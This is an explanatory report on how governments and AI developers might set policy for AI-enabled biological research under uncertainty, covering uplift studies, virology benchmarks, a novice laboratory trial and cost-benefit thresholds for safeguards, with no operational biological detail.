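# Policy responses to scientific uncertainty about AI-enabled biological research

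## AI in biology, the feared harms and the two policy errors

AI-enabled biological research uses artificial intelligence (AI) to study living things, predict how they behave and design new biological molecules. Researchers use it to look for drugs, speed up work on vaccines and track how viruses change. Some of the same systems might also help someone start an epidemic, though experts disagree about how much. Governments and AI companies have to set rules in the meantime. They can go wrong by leaving a serious risk alone until it causes harm, or by restricting worthwhile research.

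### The kinds of AI system

A general language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained mainly on text and produces text. A biologist can use one to search the scientific literature and combine its findings, write code for analysing data, or work out why an experiment failed.

A biological AI model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and makes predictions about molecules or designs new ones. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the paired units of DNA, and can generate new sequences as long as a genome. Such designs already have a medical use. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a study of AI in scientific discovery, reports that researchers have used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, against treatment-resistant bacterial strains.

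An AI agent is a language model that has memory and access to other software, and can carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. An agent lets a person run a biological AI model without mastering its technical commands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of CRISPR-GPT, an agent for planning such work.

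These differences affect which safeguards can work. A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests. A biological AI model has no representation of what its user intends, as Chan and colleagues point out, so it cannot refuse anything. Protection has to come from outside the model, through the choice of training data, limits on who may use it, and checks on what it produces. Agents complicate matters further because they combine the two technologies. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may have abilities that testing each part alone would not reveal.

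### The feared harms

Most public concern is that AI could let people with little training do work that once took years of study, so that many more people could attempt an attack. The Frontier Model Forum calls this lowering the barriers to entry. It treats raising the ceiling of harm as a separate problem, in which a trained team, perhaps backed by a state, might use AI to design something worse than it could have made unaided. A rule that stops novices may do little about such a team, which has its own experts and equipment.

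People can also cause harm without intending to. Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse, and biosafety is protection against accidents in legitimate research. AI affects both. It can make well-meant but dangerous experiments easier to carry out, and Chan and colleagues add that an automated laboratory with a badly specified goal could produce something hazardous without any malicious intent.

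Governments pay attention to harms that nobody has yet seen because the worst case is so large. The biologist Steph Guerra said in an interview about the biosecurity strategy of RAND, an American research institute, that her team had concentrated on events at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths (RAND, 2026). She noted that one such event has already occurred naturally, the influenza of 1918, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. AI has caused nothing comparable, and Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then shown in the laboratory that it worked.

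### Why information is not enough

Uplift is researchers' term for how much AI improves a person's performance compared with existing tools such as the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners working at computers, describes uplift as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a task requires. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

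An attacker also needs the intention to do harm, the right materials and equipment, and practical skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire through laboratory work and rarely write down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of an intergovernmental summit on AI safety, describes a disagreement among experts. Some think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still firm barriers for novices, while others think that AI can now supply part of the tacit knowledge too. Controlled trials have so far found clearer gains from AI in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

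To see why the disagreement matters, suppose that a novice must complete two steps, with a one in ten chance of completing the first and a one in a thousand chance of completing the second. The chance of completing both is one in 10,000. If AI makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises to one in a thousand, a tenfold uplift, but the attempt still nearly always fails. Whether this uplift is a large danger depends on how many people try, how much harm a success would do, and whether AI will one day help with the second step too.

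How much AI helps also depends on the kind of attacker. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone individual gains mostly information and troubleshooting advice, while an organised group can pool skills to act on the same information. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, are already past many of the checks that would stop an outsider. States start with advanced capabilities and so gain less in relative terms, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to one that would fail anyway.

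### The research in dispute

Biology is hard to regulate because harmful and useful work overlap. Research whose results can be used for both benefit and harm is called dual-use research. For example, predicting how a virus might change to escape human immunity can help vaccine makers prepare, but a person with bad intentions could want the same prediction. A regulator who looks only at the method often cannot tell the two users apart.

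Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the phrase covers much harmless biology, such as altering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is over work that makes pathogens more dangerous, which scientists may do to understand a threat before it appears in nature. US policy calls this "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *Life Sciences Research*, a University of Notre Dame guidance page for the university's scientists, gives the federal definition as work that enhances the properties of a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. Under this narrower definition, reviewers must still decide how much added danger is too much.

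Synthesis screening comes later. Laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check the order and the customer's identity. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Screening can therefore check a design whether a person or an AI model produced it.

### Who can restrict what

No single body controls the whole path from an idea to a physical organism. Chan and colleagues map the powers of funders, regulators, DNA suppliers and AI developers, among others. Scientific journals and public data repositories also have powers.

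| Who | What they can restrict | Where their power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Which projects receive money, and on what safety conditions | Work that someone else pays for |
| Legislators and regulators | Research, sales and AI products, with legal penalties | National borders |
| DNA suppliers | The sale of synthetic DNA, through synthesis screening | Research that needs nothing from them |
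| AI developers | Training data, access to a model and, for chatbots, which requests it refuses | Copies of a model after its open release |
| Journals | Which results they publish, and in how much detail | Results that scientists publish elsewhere |
| Data repositories | Who may download sensitive data | Data that users have already copied |

An AI developer has strong control over a model that runs on its own computers, because it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then run and alter a private copy. The weights of many biological AI models are already public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that examined 57 leading AI-enabled biological tools in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A law telling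 developers to restrict access to these tools would come too late, and the remaining options lie mostly with DNA suppliers, funders and laboratories. Control over a dataset is also lost once it is released, which is one reason to settle the rules for sensitive data beforehand. One proposal would grade biological datasets by how useful they would be for training a harmful model, with tighter limits on access at each higher grade.

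Governments have the broadest powers and use them selectively. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the United States barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in biology, however, and left research that uses AI eligible for funding.

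### The two errors

Inaction is the error of leaving a risk unaddressed when a worthwhile measure was available. A government that faces a real danger but has no worthwhile measure available has not committed this error. Synthesis screening offers a possible example of inaction. Chan and colleagues find that no binding regime verifies what suppliers do. If a legislature has good grounds to believe that a screening law would be worthwhile and still passes none, that is inaction, even if nobody ever misuses an order.

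Excessive restriction means limiting research or tools more than the reduction in risk justifies. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health suspended funding for 40 experiments in an effort to stop dangerous gain-of-function research. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included projects on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. If those critics were right, the suspensions interrupted useful research and barely improved public safety.

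Reducing one of the two errors does not necessarily increase the other. A government can commit both in the same year by suspending low-risk experiments and leaving DNA sales without a binding rule. It can also reduce both at once by shifting its effort from restrictions that achieve little to ones that achieve a lot. People who argue about whether AI in biology needs "more" or "less" regulation tend to miss this.

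### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence would help governments make fewer errors of either kind, but waiting for it is also risky. Bengio and colleagues, whose assessment drew on more than 100 experts, call this the "evidence dilemma". They explain that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and interpret. If a government acts early, its measures may turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, and may be hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy to resolve the dilemma.

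The term was already in use in the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In the original wording, reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while delay could even make mitigation impossible, for instance if AI capabilities advanced in sudden leaps. For biology, the case against waiting is therefore strongest if dangerous abilities could arrive with little warning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers do not expect large sudden jumps so long as investment in AI grows steadily, so they think a developer can reasonably defer addressing some risks until the evidence improves. They do not extend this to waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

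How much evidence governments should require before acting is itself disputed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of the evidence-based AI policy movement, quotes an article by seventeen authors who want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. That standard is sensible for a broad research ban, which is burdensome and may be difficult to reverse, but the case for it is much less persuasive for a light measure that officials could drop next year. Bengio and colleagues recount that several AI developers acted on weak evidence in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting for proof.

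Policymakers can therefore act early without imposing excessive restrictions, and waiting is sometimes a deliberate choice rather than inaction. For example, it may be entirely reasonable to wait three months for the result of a good trial.

### Judging a decision by what was known

Either error should be judged by what decision-makers knew or could easily have found out when they chose, rather than by the outcome. Suppose that a measure would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted epidemic from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 90 per cent if the government refused the measure and about 95 per cent if it adopted it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be likely either way, and would not show that adopting the measure was excessive or that refusing it was right.

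A disaster is also weak evidence that officials were wrong not to act. An epidemic might have a natural origin, or an attacker might have used a method that no available measure would have blocked. Even if a measure would have worked, officials may have had good reason at the time to think the risk too small to justify it. Investigators can settle such questions only if the officials recorded how likely they thought the harm was, and why.

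## What the evidence shows and why it leaves the risk uncertain

Researchers cannot directly test how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic, because they would have to help someone start one. Instead, they study parts of the process: how well a model answers written questions, what a beginner can do with it at a computer, and what a beginner can do with it in a laboratory. AI's advantage shrinks from the first of these to the last. The best models outscore every virologist who took a leading written test, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI finished the core work no more often than beginners without it.

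### Written tests of AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that lets researchers compare AI models with one another and with people. The most widely used benchmark for dangerous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting experiments. They cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material.

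The scoring is strict, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model or person earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in sixteen tries, and a longer one far less often. The 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1 per cent, partly because misjudging one statement loses all credit for the question.

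OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44 per cent according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public table of results. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Scores have risen slowly since then. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 52.0 per cent in SecureBio's testing, above every expert in the comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts OpenAI's next flagship at about 54 per cent, and OpenAI reports 55.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Gaps of a point or two between these models mean little, since different teams tested them under different settings.

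Safety training has also made scores harder to interpret, because a model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore reports a second figure that counts refusals as correct. The score a model would get if it answered every question lies somewhere between the two. Astra's second figure on the virology test is 63.1 per cent. On another set of 60 questions, about tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct raises Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent, past the expert benchmark of 80 per cent.

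Astra does not beat experts on every test. OpenAI also asked it to find and fix mistakes in published laboratory procedures, without multiple-choice options. It scored 41 per cent, or 45 per cent with refusals counted as correct, while a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54 per cent. But on a similar test built from unpublished procedures, it scored 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a scientist at the same percentile.

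All these tests give the model a well-framed problem. A beginner whose cells have died must notice which details matter, ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a beginner could do the work with the model's help. Low scores used to be more informative, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to replace them. METR points out that developers used low scores to help rule out danger, but can no longer do so because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

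Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from a model before its release. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises usually end when the harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. Red teams also rarely check what the same user could have achieved with a search engine, and without that comparison they cannot measure uplift.

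### Beginners at a computer

Measuring uplift requires comparing people with AI to people without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports such a comparison for computer-based biology, with 57 beginners and eight sets of problems. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had a scientific background and could program, each typically did one long computing task with or without AI.

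With AI, accuracy more than tripled, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent after statistical adjustment. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 times is larger because it is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer rather than the share of answers that were right. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and much of the evidence on written questions comes from just ten beginners.

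The models often did better alone than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent without human help, while beginners using AI scored 25 per cent. The beginners evidently failed to get, or didn't trust, some of the right answers the models could give. Uplift could therefore grow if users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

AI showed no benefit on one task, a long virology problem in which beginners with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI usually helps partly by finding such sources. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

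Beginners were also far too confident. When those with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Overconfidence matters little in a written test, but in a laboratory a single unnoticed mistake can ruin weeks of work. The study included only computer-based tasks, so it could not show how many of these better answers would have worked with real cells and equipment.

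### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial that comes closest to answering that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

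Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. These precautions matter more because the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, was among the funders.

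The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results leaned towards AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the steps come in sequence and people who get an early lead tend to keep it, so this count is weaker evidence than it seems.

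Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help. They chose this analysis after completion rates were lower than expected, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

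The records also show that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials when participants had to assemble DNA. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

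A real attempt could be harder or easier than the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as someone outside a trial would, and the organisers had simplified some of the work. But someone outside a trial could take longer than eight weeks, work in the evenings, ask other people for help and use newer AI. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, accepts that trials may overstate or understate the real effect.

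No comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. One reason is how long these trials take. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. As a precaution, based largely on written tests, OpenAI treats Astra as capable of giving novices meaningful help, but it acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

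### What the trial could have detected

"No significant difference" means that the gap between the groups was too small to rule out chance, not that AI made no difference. The size of the gap a trial can detect depends on its statistical power, the probability of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size is real.

The tasks proved far harder than the Active Site team had expected. It had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case 150 participants would have given it a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only five participants in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

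The table shows what a trial of this size could detect if 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI. The first two rows use the power figures that Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial. The third is a standard calculation for groups of about 76.

| True success rate with AI | Change from 6.6 per cent | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 per cent | Odds of success double | 36 per cent |
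| About 17 per cent | Odds of success triple | 73 per cent |
| About 21 to 22 per cent | Success rate more than triples | 80 per cent |

If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing it. METR gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would be informative for policy. From a baseline of 6.6 per cent, that is close to the smallest increase that a trial of this size could reliably detect.

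Statistical power describes what a trial can be expected to detect before its results are in. Once they are, the range of effects that fit the data is a better guide. For completing the core tasks, the 95 per cent interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. (The estimate for a typical task has the same upper bound by coincidence.) The data are therefore consistent with either a doubling of the success rate or a large reduction.

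Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be dangerous, then test whether the data rule it out. This method, called equivalence testing, allows a trial to provide evidence of safety instead of merely failing to find a problem. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement. The upper end of the trial's interval is well below that, so its results count strongly against fivefold uplift for beginners using mid-2025 models. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold result in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

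The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots transformed what beginners could do in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots made no difference, and it gives no reason to assume that models released a year later have the same limits.

### Experts and newly designed viruses

A trial of novices is weak evidence about whether AI could help a trained team design something new. The AI-designed bacteriophages are more relevant because they show that AI can help design working viruses. But bacteriophages infect bacteria, and skilled scientists had to build and test the designs. To cause a human epidemic, a virus would also have to overcome human immunity and spread between people, which the bacteriophage work did not test.

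General language models look weaker at this kind of design. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein would affect its function, and it fell short of the company's warning thresholds on all four tests. These results are only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI set the thresholds largely by expert judgement and admits this was difficult.

Biologists at SecureBio who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol found that it gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, though the model still needed human judgement. SecureBio had no control group, so the finding is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. A controlled trial would be difficult to run. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to create something nobody has made before.

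### How expert reviews read the evidence

Reviewers of much the same evidence have reached different conclusions. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined research on two possible dangers: chatbots that help people find information and plan an attack, and biological AI models that help them design something harmful. They judged many of the studies speculative or weak in method. They concluded that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk, and called for more rigorous tests.

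*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, focused on biological AI models. The committee behind it concluded that existing models could help design simpler things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data were lacking. It added that any design would still have to be made and tested physically. The bacteriophage results have since weakened the conclusion about virus design, at least for simple viruses that infect bacteria, but they have not removed the need for physical production and testing.

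RAND has published conflicting assessments of the risk. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a hypothetical attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments underestimated the danger. They wrote that developers had exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge, much of which a model can put into words, and that the models they tested could already give accurate guidance on difficult laboratory work.

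These reviews differ partly over what to assume when the evidence is poor. Peppin and colleagues want a demonstrated route to harm before they call a risk immediate. Brent and McKelvey worry more about a barrier that everyone relies on but nobody has properly tested. Both positions are reasonable, and neither group had the Active Site results when writing.

Those results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although specialists had expected this to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. That supports Brent and McKelvey's doubts about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. But the models' errors in assembling DNA count against the claim that their guidance was already reliable enough for a beginner to follow. The sceptics were right to demand better trials, and the best one so far found at most a modest effect. However, the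 sceptics' reassurance applied to the models of 2024 and may not hold for those of 2026.

### What the rarity of past attacks can show

Biological attacks have been rare, and nobody is known to have deliberately started a pandemic in modern times. Sceptics can fairly take this as evidence that such attacks are difficult, unattractive or both. This record also makes it hard to defend very high estimates of what the risk was before AI.

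A record without deliberate pandemics cannot show that the risk was negligible. Suppose nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in 50 years. If the true chance had been 6 per cent a year, a run of 50 years without one would still occur about one time in twenty. The record is therefore strong evidence against annual risks above 6 per cent, but it is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. That difference matters greatly for an event that could kill millions of people.

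The record is even less informative about AI, because capable models are so new. If AI had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe tenfold, from 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent, the probability of two years without one would have fallen only from 99.6 per cent to 96 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe since models overtook virologists on written tests is therefore almost as likely with such an increase as without it.

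Why attacks have been rare matters more, and past cases suggest more than one reason. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its attempts at biological attack failed, apparently because of practical difficulties. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to several addresses in the United States, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the government's biodefence programme. Thousands of other scientists have had comparable skills and never used them to harm anyone, which suggests that very few capable people want to.

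Even a modest uplift from AI could be dangerous if many people wish to cause an epidemic and lack only the ability, but a large uplift might add very little risk if hardly anyone wishes to. The few known cases cannot settle which is closer to the truth, particularly since the public may never hear of plots that failed or that the authorities stopped early.

### What more trials could settle

More research would reduce some of this uncertainty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need between 250 and 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. METR puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million and says that adding another model for existing participants to use is straightforward. It sees a shortage of people with the skills to run such trials as a bigger problem than money.

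Researchers could also learn more from each participant by allowing more time, so that more people finish, or by planning from the start to measure progress through each step. They could teach one group to use AI well and see whether this narrows the gap between the knowledge in the models and what beginners achieve. Trials with experts would help fill the largest hole in the evidence.

Results will go out of date quickly, so METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest linking the two by estimating statistically how well changes in benchmark scores predict changes in uplift. Only one large laboratory trial has been completed, so there is not yet enough data to do this for practical biology.

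Even a perfect trial would leave the risk uncertain, because the risk depends on how many people make a serious attempt as well as on how much AI helps them. The Active Site estimate for a typical task ranges from 0.74 to 2.62, so its upper end is about three and a half times its lower end. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of serious attempts is between one a decade and one a year. The highest estimate of the risk would then be about 35 times the lowest. Measuring uplift exactly would reduce that to ten times, but not further, because a trial can't measure the number of attempts.

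Studies of volunteers in a supervised laboratory cannot show how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether easier access to knowledge would lead more of them to try, or how often the police would stop them. Criminal and intelligence records help somewhat, but they mainly cover plots that were discovered. For the rest, governments have to rely on experts' judgement about people and events that those experts have had little chance to observe.

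## How to weigh acting too late against restricting too much

A government can decide on a safeguard against an AI-assisted epidemic if it knows whether the epidemic is likely enough to justify the safeguard. This can be much easier to judge than the exact probability. If a safeguard is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01 per cent, an expert who estimates 0.1 per cent and an expert who estimates 1 per cent can both support it.

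### The action threshold

Suppose that a harm has probability p of happening in a given year and would cause a loss L, measured in money. A measure that removes a share r of the risk saves p × r × L a year on average. If the measure costs C a year, it pays for itself when

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the measure is worth its cost:

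action threshold = C ÷ (r × L)

The threshold is low for a measure that has small drawbacks and guards against an enormous harm, and high for one that has large drawbacks and barely works. Inaction means doing nothing despite good grounds to put the probability above the threshold, while excessive restriction means adopting the measure when the evidence indicates a probability below it.

To include deaths in L, governments put a money value on reducing risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research group GovAI, uses the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's value of $8.75 million.

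### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a package of safeguards costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of a human-caused outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. The action threshold is then $1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2 per cent, or one chance in 500 each year.

The probabilities in the table are forecasts from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on the risk of such an outbreak in 2028.

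| Forecast | Probability | Average yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.005 per cent | $25 million | −$975 million |
| Median | 0.3 per cent | $1.5 billion | +$500 million |
| 75th percentile | 1 per cent | $5 billion | +$4 billion |

Informed people fall on both sides of the threshold. A forecaster at the 25th percentile would think the package a waste of money, while one at the 75th would think it reckless to refuse, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The median is also close enough to the threshold that modest news can affect whether the package seems worthwhile. After the forecasters learned the results of the Active Site trial, their median fell to 0.2 per cent, at which the package breaks even.

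The choice of r deserves as much scrutiny as the forecasts. The survey asked about all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents and attacks carried out without AI, so a safeguard on AI models alone could hardly halve the total risk. If AI accounted for a third of the risk and the package halved that third, r would be one-sixth and the threshold would rise to 0.6 per cent, twice the median forecast. Using the risk from all causes to defend an AI safeguard therefore overstates the case for it.

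The value chosen for L errs in the opposite direction. The survey covered outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. At $8.75 million per death, 100,000 deaths come to $875 billion, so the example assumes an outbreak close to the smallest that would qualify.

### What better information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Suppose officials have narrowed the yearly risk to two possibilities, 0.05 per cent and 0.7 per cent, and think them equally likely. The lower figure is invented, and the higher one is the forecasters' median estimate assuming a repeat of the Active Site trial finds a fivefold uplift.

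The package loses $750 million a year if the true risk is 0.05 per cent and gains $2.5 billion a year if it is 0.7 per cent. Officials who consider the two equally likely should adopt it, because the average gain is $875 million a year. If they knew the true risk, they would adopt the package only in the dangerous case, gaining $2.5 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.25 billion a year. Knowing the true risk is therefore worth $375 million a year, the difference between the two averages.

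Real studies are less reliable, which quickly reduces their value. Suppose that a study would point to the true figure four times in five. If it pointed to the low figure, officials should drop the package, because keeping it would lose about $100 million a year on average. Allowing for its mistakes, the study would be worth about $50 million a year. A study that was right three times in four would be worth nothing for this decision, because neither result would change what officials should do. Even after a reassuring result, the remaining chance of the higher risk would justify the package.

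Even $50 million a year is about 26 times what the whole Active Site trial cost. That comparison strongly supports funding more trials, but it overstates the value of any single trial, because uplift is only part of the risk and a trial might identify the true figure less than 80% of the time.

### When a decision cannot be undone

Officials can use the same method to value waiting for evidence. The next table extends the example to five years and assumes that officials learn the true risk at the end of the first year. The amounts are average net gains, with no discounting of later years.

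| Choice | First year | Next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the package permanently | $0.875 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.375 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Adopt it now and review after a year | $0.875 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.875 billion |

Waiting is better than adopting the package permanently, even though the package is worthwhile on average. Waiting gives up $875 million in the first year, but avoiding the chance of four more years of needless cost is worth $1.5 billion. If officials took more than 18 months to learn whether the risk is low, adopting the package permanently would be better than waiting. Adopting it now and reviewing it later is better than either option, provided that officials would drop it if the risk proved low.

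The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces this reasoning to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They showed in 1974 that a reversible choice has extra value, known as quasi-option value, when uncertainty may shrink later. For example, leaving a rainforest standing for a year keeps open uses that felling it would rule out. But inaction can be irreversible too, as when greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and stay there for a century or more.

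In AI-enabled biology, this argument applies most clearly to publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and that an open release would bring $2 billion a year in benefits if it is harmless and do $1 billion a year of net harm if it is not. Releasing it now would be worth $500 million a year on average, or $2.5 billion over five years. Testing it for a year, then releasing it only if it is harmless, would be worth an average of $4 billion over the same five years, even if nobody could use the model during testing. The developer should therefore wait, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

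Restrictions can have lasting effects as well. A research team that breaks up during a ban may not come back together when the ban ends, so officials should not assume that every restriction is reversible just because they can repeal it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

C should include the value of research that a measure prevents, but this is very hard to estimate beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum cites a model that in 2025 produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which may lead to new therapies. An official deciding on access to that model a year earlier could not have credibly estimated the discovery's value. Leaving such benefits out treats them as worth nothing, which is certainly wrong. If the package in the example also prevented $1 billion worth of research a year, its threshold would double to 0.4 per cent, and the median forecaster would oppose it.

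Some of the lost research would have made people safer. If the package halves the chance of an outbreak but slows vaccine development enough that any outbreak does 40 per cent more damage, expected losses fall by 30 per cent instead of 50. The threshold then rises to about 0.33 per cent, slightly above the median forecast. Slower vaccine development would also make natural epidemics worse, which the example does not include.

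Very large losses push the threshold the other way. Most epidemics are small and a few are enormous, so the average death toll depends heavily on very rare events. Righetti compared several estimates based on past epidemics and found average death tolls of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

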